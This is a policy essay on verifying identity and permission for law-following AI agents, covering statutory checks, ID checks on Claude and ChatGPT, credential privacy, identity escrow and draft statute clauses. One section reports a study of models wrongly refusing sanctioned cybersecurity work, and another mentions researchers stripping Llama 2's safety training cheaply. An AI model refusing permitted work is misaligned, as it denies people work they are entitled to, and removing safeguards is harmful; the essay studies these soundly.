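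Requiring approval from two officials adds little protection unless they judge independently. Suppose each would wrongly approve 10% of unlawful requests. Two independent officials would both approve 1% of them. If one works for the other and goes along with the boss's mistakes four times out of five, both would approve 8%, close to the 10% that one official would approve alone.

Section 3252 includes checks of this kind. The defense secretary must consult other officials, state in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

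Hegseth's documents repeated the statutory phrase about less intrusive measures, but the California court found no discussion of any such measure in the record. The four-page memo that supplied the government's reasons came from Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, so one party to the argument was assessing the other. An agent that checked only for a signature and the right words would have accepted the paperwork. To catch the problem, it would have had to check that the record contained the reasons and that the right official had written the assessment.

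The court could find these defects because the government had to produce its records. An agent can help by logging each order, who gave it and the legal basis they claimed. Someone outside the principal's control should hold a copy, since an agency that breaks the law has a motive to delete the evidence. For secret work, a court or an inspector general could hold the copy.

Later review is still a weak remedy for irreversible acts, and sometimes the law restricts it. Lawfare describes a clause that appears to bar courts from reviewing a supply-chain decision when the government limits what it discloses, but argues that Anthropic had several ways around the clause. Anthropic could also afford to litigate in two courts at once, unlike most people subjected to an unlawful search.

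### Prohibitions that no credential should unlock

Verifying identity serves no purpose when a prohibition is unconditional, as the ban on torture is. Under Bayes' rule, if the odds that a request is lawful start at zero, no credential can raise them. Asking for a credential would only suggest to the principal that the right one might unlock the prohibited conduct.

Agents should arguably also refuse some acts that could occasionally be lawful. Suppose an order to detain a large group of opposition politicians were lawful once in 10,000 times. A check would have to be extraordinarily accurate to justify letting an agent carry it out, and the government giving the order would probably control the credentials. Refusal does less harm than it might seem to, because human officers can still carry out the rare lawful order, and they can be prosecuted if they wrongly judge an order to be lawful.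 This advantage will shrink if governments replace most of those officers with agents.

The list should be short, since each item takes a decision away from elected officials. A legislature has a better claim to write it than a company does.

It should also describe acts rather than rely only on legal labels. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised the CIA that waterboarding, which simulates drowning, would not violate the federal law against torture. The department later withdrew the advice. An agent told only to refuse "torture" might have accepted the opinion, which carried genuine signatures from properly identified officials. A ban on helping anyone simulate drowning during an interrogation is less open to legal dispute.

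### When officials and courts disagree

Most disputes about official power are less clear-cut than those about torture, and an agent can go wrong by trusting either side too much. On 27 February, Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the order. A contractor's agent that assumed a cabinet secretary's public order must be lawful would have cancelled contracts for no valid reason.

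In September, an agent could have made the opposite mistake. After the California ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reported. The Section 4713 designation was still in force, although his announcement may have looked like defiance of the court. An agent that had read only the California judgment might have wrongly refused to apply the designation.

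An agent should therefore give a binding court order priority over an official's interpretation of the law, after checking which parties and decisions the order covers. If no court has ruled and the act can be undone, the agent can reasonably rely on its prediction of how a court would rule. For example, a department that wrongly cancels a software contract can reinstate it and pay compensation. A missile strike cannot be undone, so the agent should require much stronger grounds for believing that an instruction to launch one is lawful. If the agent is in doubt, it should refer the instruction to a human who has the authority to decide and can be punished for deciding badly.

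## Anonymity, privacy and exclusion

Almost everyone who shows an AI company a passport is honest. In the earlier example, 9,900 of the 10,000 requests were lawful, so an identity check would examine 99 lawful users for every wrongdoer. Those 99 give up some privacy and risk having their documents stolen from whoever stores them. A few can't pass the check because they have no passport or have one the company doesn't accept.

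### Identity and age checks on Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic and OpenAI both check some of their ordinary users, but they want to know different things. Anthropic's check establishes who a Claude user is, while OpenAI's general check on ChatGPT is about whether the user is an adult. The companies' help pages, including OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, give these details:

| | Claude identity check | ChatGPT age check |
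|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Use of certain capabilities, routine integrity checks, or safety and legal reasons | Software predicts that the user may be under 18, or local law requires a check |
| What the user shows | A physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie | A live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country |
| Who holds the images | Persona, under rules that Anthropic sets | Persona |
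| How long | No stated period | Up to seven days after the check |
| What the AI company gets | Access to the records through Persona's platform | A date of birth or an age estimate |

When Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June 2026, a spokesperson said it would ask only a small group of Claude users to verify their identity, those whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, so that they could appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the change to consumer accounts. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that the data can include the ID number and date of birth. It can also include a template of the user's facial geometry. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, its general rule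 is to keep consumer data "as long as reasonably necessary".

ChatGPT predicts users' ages from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they log in. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults wrongly placed in the teen version, some of whom said they would rather cancel than send a selfie to prove their age. An adult who refuses to verify can usually keep using the teen version, which restricts subjects such as graphic violence. But OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* says that the check is compulsory in Italy, where users who miss the deadline can lose access to their accounts until they complete it.

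In some US states, Apple and Google must tell apps whether a user is under 18. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* says that the Claude app blocks anyone the companies identify as a minor. Because Claude has no teen version, an adult mistaken for a minor loses access to the app entirely, whereas a service with a teen version could still offer limited access.

Users also worry that a check introduced for one purpose will be used for another. Some suspected that Anthropic had changed its policy to enforce the June nationality order. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that the company had announced its age checks months earlier and that most US driver's licences don't show citizenship. An Anthropic engineer denied any connection. The suspicion was probably wrong in this case, but a company that has people's documents can more easily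 comply when a government demands a new use for them.

### Stolen licence scans

In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a company that handled its customer support. The Record reported that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. SecurityWeek reported that the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos, a figure Discord dismissed as part of an extortion attempt. The vendor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages, which is much the same reason Claude users with flagged accounts now send their documents.

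A far larger theft, from IDScan, came to light in September 2026. Bars, car rental firms and cannabis shops use IDScan's software to check visitors' IDs. When someone scans a licence at the door, the image goes to the company's cloud storage (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). A dark-web marketplace offered more than 153 million of these scans from the United States and Canada (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*). IDScan put a notice on its website but told search engines not to list the page.

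The true number is uncertain. The sellers had a motive to exaggerate. IDScan told state authorities that the hackers had taken at least 13 to 15 million licences, but its investigation was still under way, so that figure may rise.

Neither IDScan nor Discord's vendor runs the checks for Claude or ChatGPT. But thieves can use stolen scans to impersonate people elsewhere, so each large leak makes every other check that relies on a photographed card a little less reliable. Victims can't change their face or date of birth as they could a password. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* that six members of Congress asked identity-verification companies in November to explain how they protect such data.

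Deleting identity documents early limits the damage from a breach. Suppose a firm checks a million people a month. If it keeps their documents for three years, a thief who copies everything at once gets 36 million. If it deletes them after seven days, the thief gets about 230,000. Early deletion helps less when nobody notices the intruder, and the IDScan breach lasted at least several months. A thief who stays for three months also collects 3 million new documents, for a total of 39 million under the first policy and 3.2 million under the second. Early deletion then cuts the loss by a factor of 12 instead of more than 150.

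### Honest people who cannot pass

The stricter check in the earlier example turned away 495 of 9,900 lawful requests (5%), and the calculation counted each as one unit of lost benefit. If the failures were due to bad luck, such as a blurry photo, most of the people affected could try again. But some people will fail every time, and they tend to be people whom other services also turn away.

Identity verification most clearly excludes people with no official identification, who number 800 to 850 million by the World Bank's recent estimates. Others have documents that a provider won't accept. Anthropic rejects expired IDs and temporary paper ones, so someone waiting for a replacement licence may have no acceptable ID. The same may be true of a woman whose abusive husband has locked away her passport, and she may badly need an agent's help to find her bank records.

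Independent researchers may have valid identity documents but no employer to vouch for them. OpenAI opens GPT-Rosalind and most of Daybreak Red only to organisations. This preference is reasonable because an institution can supervise its staff and has more to lose than an individual, but it excludes retired virologists and self-employed security testers. Accepting several kinds of evidence, as IBBIS did for laboratories without a formal biosafety approval, would let in more of them.

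A licence is also useful only if the provider can check it. A doctor in Ghana may be on her own country's register, but an AI company that consults only American and European registers will treat her as a member of the public. The company could check her licence by hand, but if that cost £73, the amount a DNA supplier spends on investigating a customer, a company earning £15 a month from her would spend about five months' revenue on the check.

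Banks faced with similar costs often drop the customer, a practice called de-risking. The US Treasury's 2023 de-risking strategy named small and medium-sized money-transfer firms and charities working in dangerous places among those most affected. The Charity & Security Network's *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017) found that two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with banks. An AI law with heavy penalties for wrongful approvals and none for wrongful rejections would encourage providers to behave the same way.

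### Suspended accounts and Russian passports

In October 2026 several Russian citizens reported losing their Claude accounts immediately after an identity check. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a paying user who lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa and similar complaints from Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic has not confirmed the cause.

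Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic's published rules exclude people who are physically in an unsupported country, companies registered in or controlled from one, and those companies' employees, wherever they live. The rules don't exclude Russians because of their citizenship. New Zealand is a supported country. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the suspensions.

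There are other possible explanations. The June version of Anthropic's help page listed opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban after verification, so a user who signed up in Russia and later moved might have broken that rule. The reports also come from people who were angry enough to post. People who pass a check rarely announce it, though some Chinese citizens did report passing.

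But if Anthropic does treat a Russian passport as a sign of living in Russia, an honest emigrant can do little about it during the check. The page asks for a passport, driver's licence or national identity card, and a New Zealand visa is none of these. The user can appeal, but Meduza cites an X post by one user who said his appeal failed.

### Refusals that depend on sex or nationality

Using a passport to guess where someone lives relies on a proxy, a fact that is easy to observe but only loosely related to the one that matters. Lawfare's workshop proceedings warn that a law-following agent might learn to use proxies without being told to. For example, it might learn from training that men commit more violent crimes than women, and then refuse a man's request that it would accept from a woman. This could break antidiscrimination law, especially under rules that consider a practice's effect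 as well as its intent.

Bayes' rule shows how such a refusal could arise. Suppose an agent helps only when the odds that a request is lawful are at least 100 to 1. If 2% of men's requests for a certain act are unlawful and 0.8% of women's are, the odds are 49 to 1 for a man and 124 to 1 for a woman. The agent would refuse every man, although 98% of men's requests are lawful.

Good evidence of permission can remove this difference. Passing the stricter check multiplies the odds by 19, to 931 to 1 for men and 2,356 to 1 for women, so the agent can help both. This is an argument for verification, because an agent that can check a licence has less reason to judge people by their sex. But an agent that required odds of 1,000 to 1 would still refuse the men and help the women.

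Verification can make an AI agent more likely to treat groups unequally, since a passport shows the holder's sex, age, nationality and face. The verifier should therefore give the agent only the result of the check, such as "licensed physician". The agent may still infer some of these traits from the user's name or writing style, so developers also need to test whether it treats matched requests from different groups alike.

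### Anonymous speech and the Texas age-check ruling

The US Constitution protects some anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002), it struck down a village rule requiring a permit to promote a cause door to door, partly because the permit revealed the holder's name.

These rulings restrict governments, so they don't prevent Anthropic from asking for ID under its own policy. They would matter if a statute required the ID check. A law that made people identify themselves before asking a chatbot about abortion or a political party would raise much the same concern as the leaflet ban. It is harder to argue that ordering an agent to break into a network is protected speech.

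*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) made some identity checks easier to defend. The Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that a state's power to keep such material from children includes the power to require proof of age, and that the burden on adults is only incidental. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, a fairly demanding test that laws often pass. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the Court should have applied its strictest test, because the law burdens speech based on its content and adults have a right to see that speech.

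By analogy, if a state may forbid unlicensed people from prescribing oxycodone, it can probably require proof of a licence from anyone who orders an AI agent to prescribe it. The ruling gives much less support to a law requiring identification for all AI use, because adults don't need a licence to read lawful information.

The Texas law also bars websites and their verifiers from keeping identifying information after the check. This protects visitors from leaks, but a tier meant to hold its users accountable would need some record of who they are.

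### Data minimisation and real-name rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation creates the same tension. It requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it. A provider that needs to know whether a user is a doctor would struggle to justify asking for her home address. The regulation also gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify people. It does not forbid identity checks, and a company may process data that a law requires it to collect.

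A victim may not discover a crime until months after it happened. By then, a provider that deletes everything after a week can no longer help. A court needs a name to summon someone but doesn't need their passport image, so one compromise is to delete the image and the selfie and keep the name and document number, encrypted and separate from the user's conversations.

Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required services such as messaging and online publishing to obtain users' real identities and refuse service to anyone who won't provide them. Rules on AI-generated content that took effect in January 2023 require providers to verify users before letting them publish. A phone number is usually enough, because Chinese phone companies must already check their customers' identities. Users may appear under nicknames, but the authorities can identify them.

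Since July 2025, people in China have also been able to verify themselves with a code from a national system instead of giving their ID number to every company. This leaves fewer copies of the number for thieves to steal. But the state runs the system and can link the code to a person, so the system protects users from companies rather than from the government.

South Korea introduced a real-name rule for large websites in 2007. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular online services. The next year the Constitutional Court struck down the rule, finding no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts. The way people post insulting comments is a poor guide to how they would behave when planning serious crimes, but the Korean case is a reason not to assume that recording users' names deters much by itself.

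### Proving a licence without giving a name

Verification doesn't have to reveal a whole document. Discord lets users share an age range from Google's app store without disclosing their exact birthdate. Discord learns only what it needs, although Google still knows more. Cryptographers call this selective disclosure, and it can work for professional licences too:

1. A licensing board checks a doctor and prepares a credential with separate entries for her name, licence number, profession and expiry date. To each entry it adds a long random number, called a salt, and computes a hash, a digital fingerprint that nobody can practically reverse.
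2. The board signs the list of hashes and sends the credential to a wallet app on the doctor's phone.
3. When she asks an agent to draft a prescription, the AI provider requests only her profession and the expiry date.
4. The wallet sends those two entries with their salts, along with the signed list. The provider recomputes the two hashes, finds them in the list and checks the board's signature.
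5. The wallet signs a fresh random number with a private key tied to the credential, which shows that the sender hasn't merely copied the file.

The provider now knows that it is dealing with a licensed physician but not which one. The salts prevent it from guessing the hidden entries. A century has only about 36,500 possible birthdates, so without a salt the provider could hash them all in an instant and look for a match.

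This design has a privacy flaw. The signature and hashes are the same every time, so they work like a serial number. If the AI provider and a pharmacy compared records, they could tell they had served the same doctor, and the licensing board could supply her name. Baum, Blazy and colleagues made this criticism of the planned European wallet in *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity's ARF* (2024).

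To stop the provider and the pharmacy from linking the doctor's visits, the board can issue many copies of the credential, each with its own salts and key, and the doctor can use each copy once. The board could still link the visits if the provider and the pharmacy showed it the copies. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this too, because it lets the doctor prove to the provider that they hold a valid signature on the statement "licensed physician" without showing the signature.

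### One credential per person

Anonymity also lets a user whom a provider has banned come back under a new name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Each issuer gives a person at most one. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and the services can't link those pseudonyms even if they cooperate with each other and the issuer.

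A wallet could compute the pseudonym from a secret and the name of the service:

pseudonym = F(secret, service)

F is a function that always gives the same output for the same inputs, and its output reveals nothing about the secret. If the doctor returns to the same AI provider, she gets the same pseudonym, so a ban or a limit on attempts still applies. At a pharmacy, she gets an unrelated pseudonym.

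A personhood credential would have to accompany a licence, because being a person does not entitle someone to unlock restricted conduct. People could lend or sell their credentials, and anyone who qualified with several issuers could get several. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that issuers could gain a great deal of power by deciding who counts as a person, and they recommend having more than one issuer.

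### The European wallet in late 2026

A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer its residents, by the end of 2026, at least one free digital identity wallet that supports selective disclosure. Italy put driving licences and health cards into a national app in late 2024, while Germany, as of 2025, planned to launch its wallet in January 2027. Banks, telephone companies and some other private services that must verify users by law or contract will have to accept the wallets about a year after the 2026 deadline.

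The regulation suits this proposal well. Governments must let authorised issuers use official records to check professional licences and powers to represent another person or a company. Services must declare in advance what data they will request, and generally may not refuse a pseudonym where the law doesn't require identification. Nobody has to use a wallet. The regulation encourages zero-knowledge proofs, but countries can meet its requirements with the simpler design based on hashes.

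AI companies would have to accept privacy-protecting digital credentials before users could benefit from them. Anthropic's general check requires a physical document, so a European with a government digital identity wallet would still have to photograph a card. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, argues that the IDScan breach strengthens the case for these credentials.

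Wallets do less to reduce exclusion. A person with no documents can't easily get one, and a wallet doesn't help the Ghanaian doctor if the provider doesn't trust her licensing board's signature.

### Identities that only a court can open

An anonymous licence lets users prove they have permission without revealing who they are. If the stricter check in the earlier example relied on such licences, it would still stop 95 of the 100 unlawful requests, but it would lose most of its deterrent effect because a victim could not find out whom to sue. Banning a pseudonym takes away the user's access to one service, which may matter little to someone who has already stolen what they wanted.

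Identity escrow is meant to preserve both privacy and deterrence. The doctor's wallet encrypts her name with the public key of an independent body, the escrow agent, and sends the result to the AI provider. The wallet also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted name matches the one on her licence, since otherwise she could encrypt a false name. The provider stores the encrypted name with its records but cannot read it. If someone uses the account for a crime, a court can order the escrow agent to decrypt that one name.

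A single escrow agent would be a tempting target for thieves, so the designers could split the key among three bodies and require any two to cooperate. If each body had an independent 5% chance of having its share stolen, the chance of at least two shares being stolen would be about 0.7%. The arrangement would also still work if one body were lost. If each body answered a valid court order 95% of the time, at least two would answer 99.3% of the time, compared with 86% if all three were required.

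Deterrence depends partly on how often the escrow opens when it should. The thief in the earlier example owned $30,000 and faced a 60% chance of punishment once verified, so the expected loss was $18,000. If victims could get the escrow opened in 80% of those cases, the chance would fall to 48% and the expected loss to $14,400. If nobody could ever open it, the thief might again face only the 5% chance of an anonymous user, an expected loss of $1,500. The looser permission check would then not be worth having, because it needs the threat of punishment to deter more than half of the wrongdoers. The stricter check doesn't depend on deterrence, so it could still work.

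The US government proposed an earlier escrow scheme that failed, the Clipper chip, in 1993. It would have encrypted phone calls while letting investigators with legal authority obtain a spare key. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that users could keep the encryption but disable the government's access. The public also fiercely opposed the scheme, and the government abandoned it. Escrowing names is less intrusive because it exposes an identity rather than a conversation, but it needs equally careful engineering.

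Identity escrow also protects users only as well as the courts do. A doctor who documents police torture has little reason to trust an escrow that a judge in her own country can open. She would be safer with a licence credential that nobody can trace to her, and an agent that only helps her write up her patients' injuries does not need her name.

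## Writing identity tiers into a legal rule

A statute about AI agents has to assign its duties to someone. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest four candidates, the people who develop, possess, deploy or use an agent, and offer sample wording for each. Developers would have to take reasonable care to ensure that their agents follow the law. Knowingly possessing an agent that doesn't follow the law would be a violation, subject to exceptions that the sample leaves blank. Anyone who deploys such an agent, which roughly means making it available to others, would be strictly liable, meaning liable even if they weren't careless. Someone who uses one would be liable only if they knew it didn't follow the law.

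An identity rule would give the developer, the deployer and the user different duties. The developer would build the agent to ask for proof and reject forgeries. The deployer would connect it to registers and keep the records, and the user would have to tell the truth. A duty on anyone who possesses a model would reach people who download one and remove its safeguards. Removing them can be cheap. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who stripped the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an openly released model, for less than $200 of computing. But a duty on possession would be hard to enforce, since a regulator can't see what people run on their own machines.

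### Approval beforehand or liability afterwards

A legislature must also decide whether to require approval of agents before release, penalise people after something goes wrong, or do both. The law does both with drivers, who need a licence before they drive and pay damages if they cause a crash. O'Keefe and colleagues think approval suits developers better than ordinary users, because there are few developers and they can absorb the cost.

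The article suggests that courts could treat deploying a lawless agent as negligent in itself, or award punitive damages against a reckless developer. A regulator could also impose a civil penalty even if the agent's illegal act hurt nobody. But the article argues that liability is probably not enough where the stakes are high, because illegal conduct may be hard to detect, causation may be hard to prove, and some defendants are immune or can't pay. For agents in high-risk government roles, it proposes requiring a minimum test score before deployment. For private developers, it mentions the lighter option of requiring them to disclose which laws an agent is instructed to follow and how reliably it does so.

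American lawmakers are considering both approaches. Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would make it easier to sue developers.

Whether a rule on identity checks should rely on testing before release or on penalties depends on what might fail. Before release, a regulator can test whether an agent asks for the right proof and rejects proof that is forged, expired or borrowed. To be 95% confident that forgeries work less than once in 1,000 attempts, the regulator would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a single success, and software can generate that many forgeries. Testing can't show whether a hospital manager will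 later sign a false consent form, so the rule has to deter that with the threat of a penalty.

### A ladder, a table or the agent's judgement

The statute must then connect principals to conduct, and there are three main designs.

The simplest tiered rule is a ladder that ranks principals, perhaps from anonymous users up through verified individuals and verified organisations to public officials. Each rung includes all the permissions of the rungs below it. A ladder is easy to run because the provider checks each user once and the agent only has to look up a rank.

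A table instead matches each prohibition to the proof that its exception requires:

| Act the agent refuses by default | Exception | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a computer network | The owner agrees | Consent signed by the owner, naming the tester, machines and dates, and an identity check on the tester |
| Moving another person's money | The account holder agrees, or someone holds a power of attorney | Approval through the account holder's bank, or a registered power of attorney |
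| Prescribing a controlled drug | A registered prescriber orders it for a medical purpose | The prescriber's signature in certified software |
| Helping with torture | None | None |

The table takes more work because somebody has to write every row, keep it current and build a way to check each kind of proof. The Heritage Foundation estimated in 2022 that the US Code contains more than 5,000 federal crimes, and state and foreign laws add many more. A legislature would have to start with a short list of serious acts that agents can perform.

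Under the last design, the statute would require the agent only to take reasonable care to find out whether a principal is entitled to give an order, and the agent would weigh whatever it knew. This law is the easiest to write but the hardest to audit, because two agents could reach different answers on the same facts and both defend them.

### A request to test a hospital's network

Suppose a user asks an agent to test a hospital's network for weaknesses, which would require probing its servers, guessing passwords and trying to get in. Suppose also that the identity tiers unlock this for verified organisations and everyone in a higher tier.

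| Principal | Outcome on the ladder | Outcome under the table | Reason for the table's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user | Refuse | Refuse | There is no consent, and nobody to hold responsible for damage |
| Verified individual without consent | Refuse | Refuse | A name is not permission |
| Verified individual with the hospital's signed consent | Refuse | Test the listed machines | The owner agreed to this tester |
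| Verified security firm without consent | Test | Refuse | Skill and good standing give the firm no right to enter |
| The same firm with signed consent | Test | Test the listed machines | The owner agreed to this firm |
| Police officer without a warrant | Test | Refuse | The office alone gives no right to search |
| Police officer with a warrant | Test | Carry out only the search in the warrant | The judge approved a search for evidence, not a security test |

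The ladder allows help for a firm that has no permission and denies it to an individual who has permission. Moving the threshold won't fix this, because the firm has the same rank with or without permission. Any threshold therefore gives the same result in both cases, and one of those results must be wrong. The same is true of the individual and the officer, so the ladder gets at least three of the six identified cases wrong wherever the legislature puts the threshold.

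In the table, a higher rank alone never turns a refusal into permission, but the hospital's signature does, for both the individual and the firm. An officer whom the hospital invited to test its network could do so on the same terms. Identity still matters because the agent has to know that the person using the consent form is the one the hospital named.

The officer's warrant permits only specific acts. In 2021 a US court let the FBI enter hundreds of computers running Microsoft's email software, without asking the owners first, to copy and delete a particular kind of malicious file. The FBI did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malware. An AI agent working under such a warrant should observe the same limits. The provider may also be stricter than the law. OpenAI's terms for government members of its cybersecurity programme allow only defensive work, so an officer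 with a valid warrant might still need another tool.

Even within a single job, scope can change whether the agent may act. Suppose the hospital has agreed to a test of its login server and staff wireless network, at night, from 14 to 18 December, without touching patient records. On the second night, the agent finds a password that also opens a server at the pathology laboratory, which belongs to another company. The hospital can't consent on the laboratory's behalf, so the agent has to refuse to log in, even though its principal is still the same trusted firm with the same valid form. The agent can tell the firm what it found, and the firm can ask the laboratory for permission.

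### How judgement performs without proof

An agent relying on its own judgement might get all seven cases right if it had reliable facts, but it often has only what the user types. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 requests that students wrote while defending live systems in a college cybersecurity competition. The organisers had sanctioned all of this work, so every refusal was a mistake.

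The models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 21.8% of those in which the student mentioned being authorised, for example by writing "I'm on the blue team", and 11.6% of the rest. Among requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50.0% of those with a claim of authority and 28.7% of those without one. Students may have mentioned their authority mainly when asking for riskier things. To test this, the researchers removed the claims and tried again, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that fall may only reflect a second try, since they rephrased requests that the models had refused.

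The figures probably overstate the problem today, because the models date from 2024 and the researchers counted vague, generic answers as refusals. But the figures fit the earlier finding that small models refuse more often when a user claims official authority. Better judgement can't fully solve the problem, because an honest tester and a criminal can type the same sentence.

The agent still needs judgement for things that no table can list. It has to recognise that "see whether you can get into the ward computers" describes a network test, and notice when a tester with perfect paperwork asks it to switch off a ventilator. The best arrangement is therefore a table for the serious acts it lists and judgement for everything else, including whether a request falls under the table. In either case, a person's rank alone should not be enough to unlock an act.

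### Tiers based on capability

Toh and Jain's tiers sort AI systems rather than acts, on the principle that access should narrow as a system becomes more capable and dangerous. Systems for learning are open to everyone, including anonymous users. Systems for exploration, meant for research and development, may require registration and an identity check as they become more powerful. Frontier systems are available only to vetted organisations for vetted purposes, with full records of use.

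They rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of its field of use, and a combined measure of purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest rating decides:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, usage and safety)

The agent in the hospital example might rate only 2 for capability. But it could rate 3 for autonomy, because it works for hours with authority to act on outside systems, and 3 for consequences, because hospitals are critical infrastructure. Those ratings would make it a frontier system. A vetted security firm could then get access to it even if the hospital had not agreed to a test, while an individual tester with the hospital's signature probably could not. Anyone could use a simple learning model anonymously, even though it might be able to write an effective threatening letter.

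The model addresses who should have access to powerful systems, so a legislature can't use it in place of a table. It could use the two together, with capability tiers to determine who gets the agent and the table to set out what the agent may do for them. Toh and Jain would have an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, assign the tiers and audit developers' evidence. Such a body could sensibly maintain the table too, since rows will need updating faster than most legislatures work. The model is an untested proposal, and Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting the best systems concentrates power and that some developers will publish their models anyway.

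### An illustrative draft

The following clauses illustrate what a statute built around a table might contain. They do not come from an actual bill. The "schedule" is the table attached to the statute.

1. *Duty.* A person who develops or deploys an AI agent must take reasonable care to ensure that it refuses every act in the schedule unless it has received and checked the proof that the schedule requires.
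2. *Attesters.* Only a person or body that the schedule names may attest that an exception applies.
3. *Reliance.* A developer or deployer that made the required checks, and had no reason to doubt an attestation, is not liable merely because the attestation was false.
4. *False attestations.* Anyone who knowingly gives a false attestation commits an offence, even if no harm follows. Anyone who gives one carelessly must pay a civil penalty.
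5. *Records.* A deployer must keep each attestation, the result of each check and a log of each scheduled act for three years.
6. *Withdrawal.* An attester may withdraw an attestation at any time, and the agent must then stop as soon as it safely can.
7. *Appeal.* A deployer that rejects an attestation must give a reason within two working days. An independent reviewer must decide any appeal within ten.
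8. *Foreign attestations.* An attestation from an approved foreign issuer is evidence of the facts it states. It gives nobody a right that local law withholds.
9. *Default.* An agent that cannot check the required proof must refuse the act, tell its principal that it has refused, and offer any lawful help it can.

### Who may attest, and who may rely on it

Letting "the owner" attest is difficult because people disagree about who the owner is. In 2019 Iowa's judicial branch hired two security testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, who set off an alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse. They showed deputies their authorisation papers, and six officers told them they were free to go, according to Diaz's *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026). The sheriff then arrived, insisted that only he could authorise such work in the courthouse, and had both men charged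 with felony burglary (Reason's *Brickbat*, 2026). Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, and in January 2026 the defendants in the testers' lawsuit agreed to pay them $600,000.

An agent that checked the judicial branch's signature would have found nothing wrong with it. A statute could reduce such disputes by requiring organisations to register in advance which officers can consent to tests of which systems. If several bodies share a building or network, each would have to sign, or at least get notice and a day or two to object. This would slow some tests, but most security firms plan their work weeks ahead.

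Critics object that the reliance clause could be too generous or too strict. A generous clause would let developers accept any official-looking document without asking questions, while a strict one would lead them to protect themselves by refusing everyone, as banks do with customers who cost too much to check. American law addresses the same problem with warrants by giving communications companies a complete defence when they hand over customer data in good faith reliance on one. The draft offers similar protection, but only if the deployer has made the checks. A deployer that ignored the fact that a consent form was signed with a free email address would lose its protection.

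Such a clause can coexist with the strict liability that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for deployers. Their sample makes a deployer liable if its agent is not law-following, and an agent that makes every required check but is deceived by an excellent forgery may still be law-following. They expect such agents to break the law occasionally and treat liability for those cases as a separate matter.

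### Penalties and records

AI companies already penalise false statements by contract. Under the OpenAI terms, false information in an application is a material breach, and the customer is responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials. The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone else sues over a use that broke the terms, and the usual cap on liability doesn't apply. Government bodies that can't legally agree to cover these costs are exempt.

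These terms protect OpenAI better than they protect the hospital, which isn't a party to them and might learn of a false consent form only after the damage, so the draft makes the false statement itself an offence. In the earlier example, a $10,000 penalty matched the expected harm from a false claim of permission. If inspectors catch only one false claim in four, the penalty has to rise to $40,000 to deter as much, which is more than a tester with $30,000 can pay. If the agent automatically notifies the hospital whenever someone presents a consent form in the hospital's name, and this raises detection to 80%, a $12,500 penalty is enough.

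The draft reserves the offence for deliberate lies because hospitals may object that the threat of punishment will make their staff afraid to sign anything. It could also waive the civil penalty for anyone who corrects a careless mistake before the agent acts on it.

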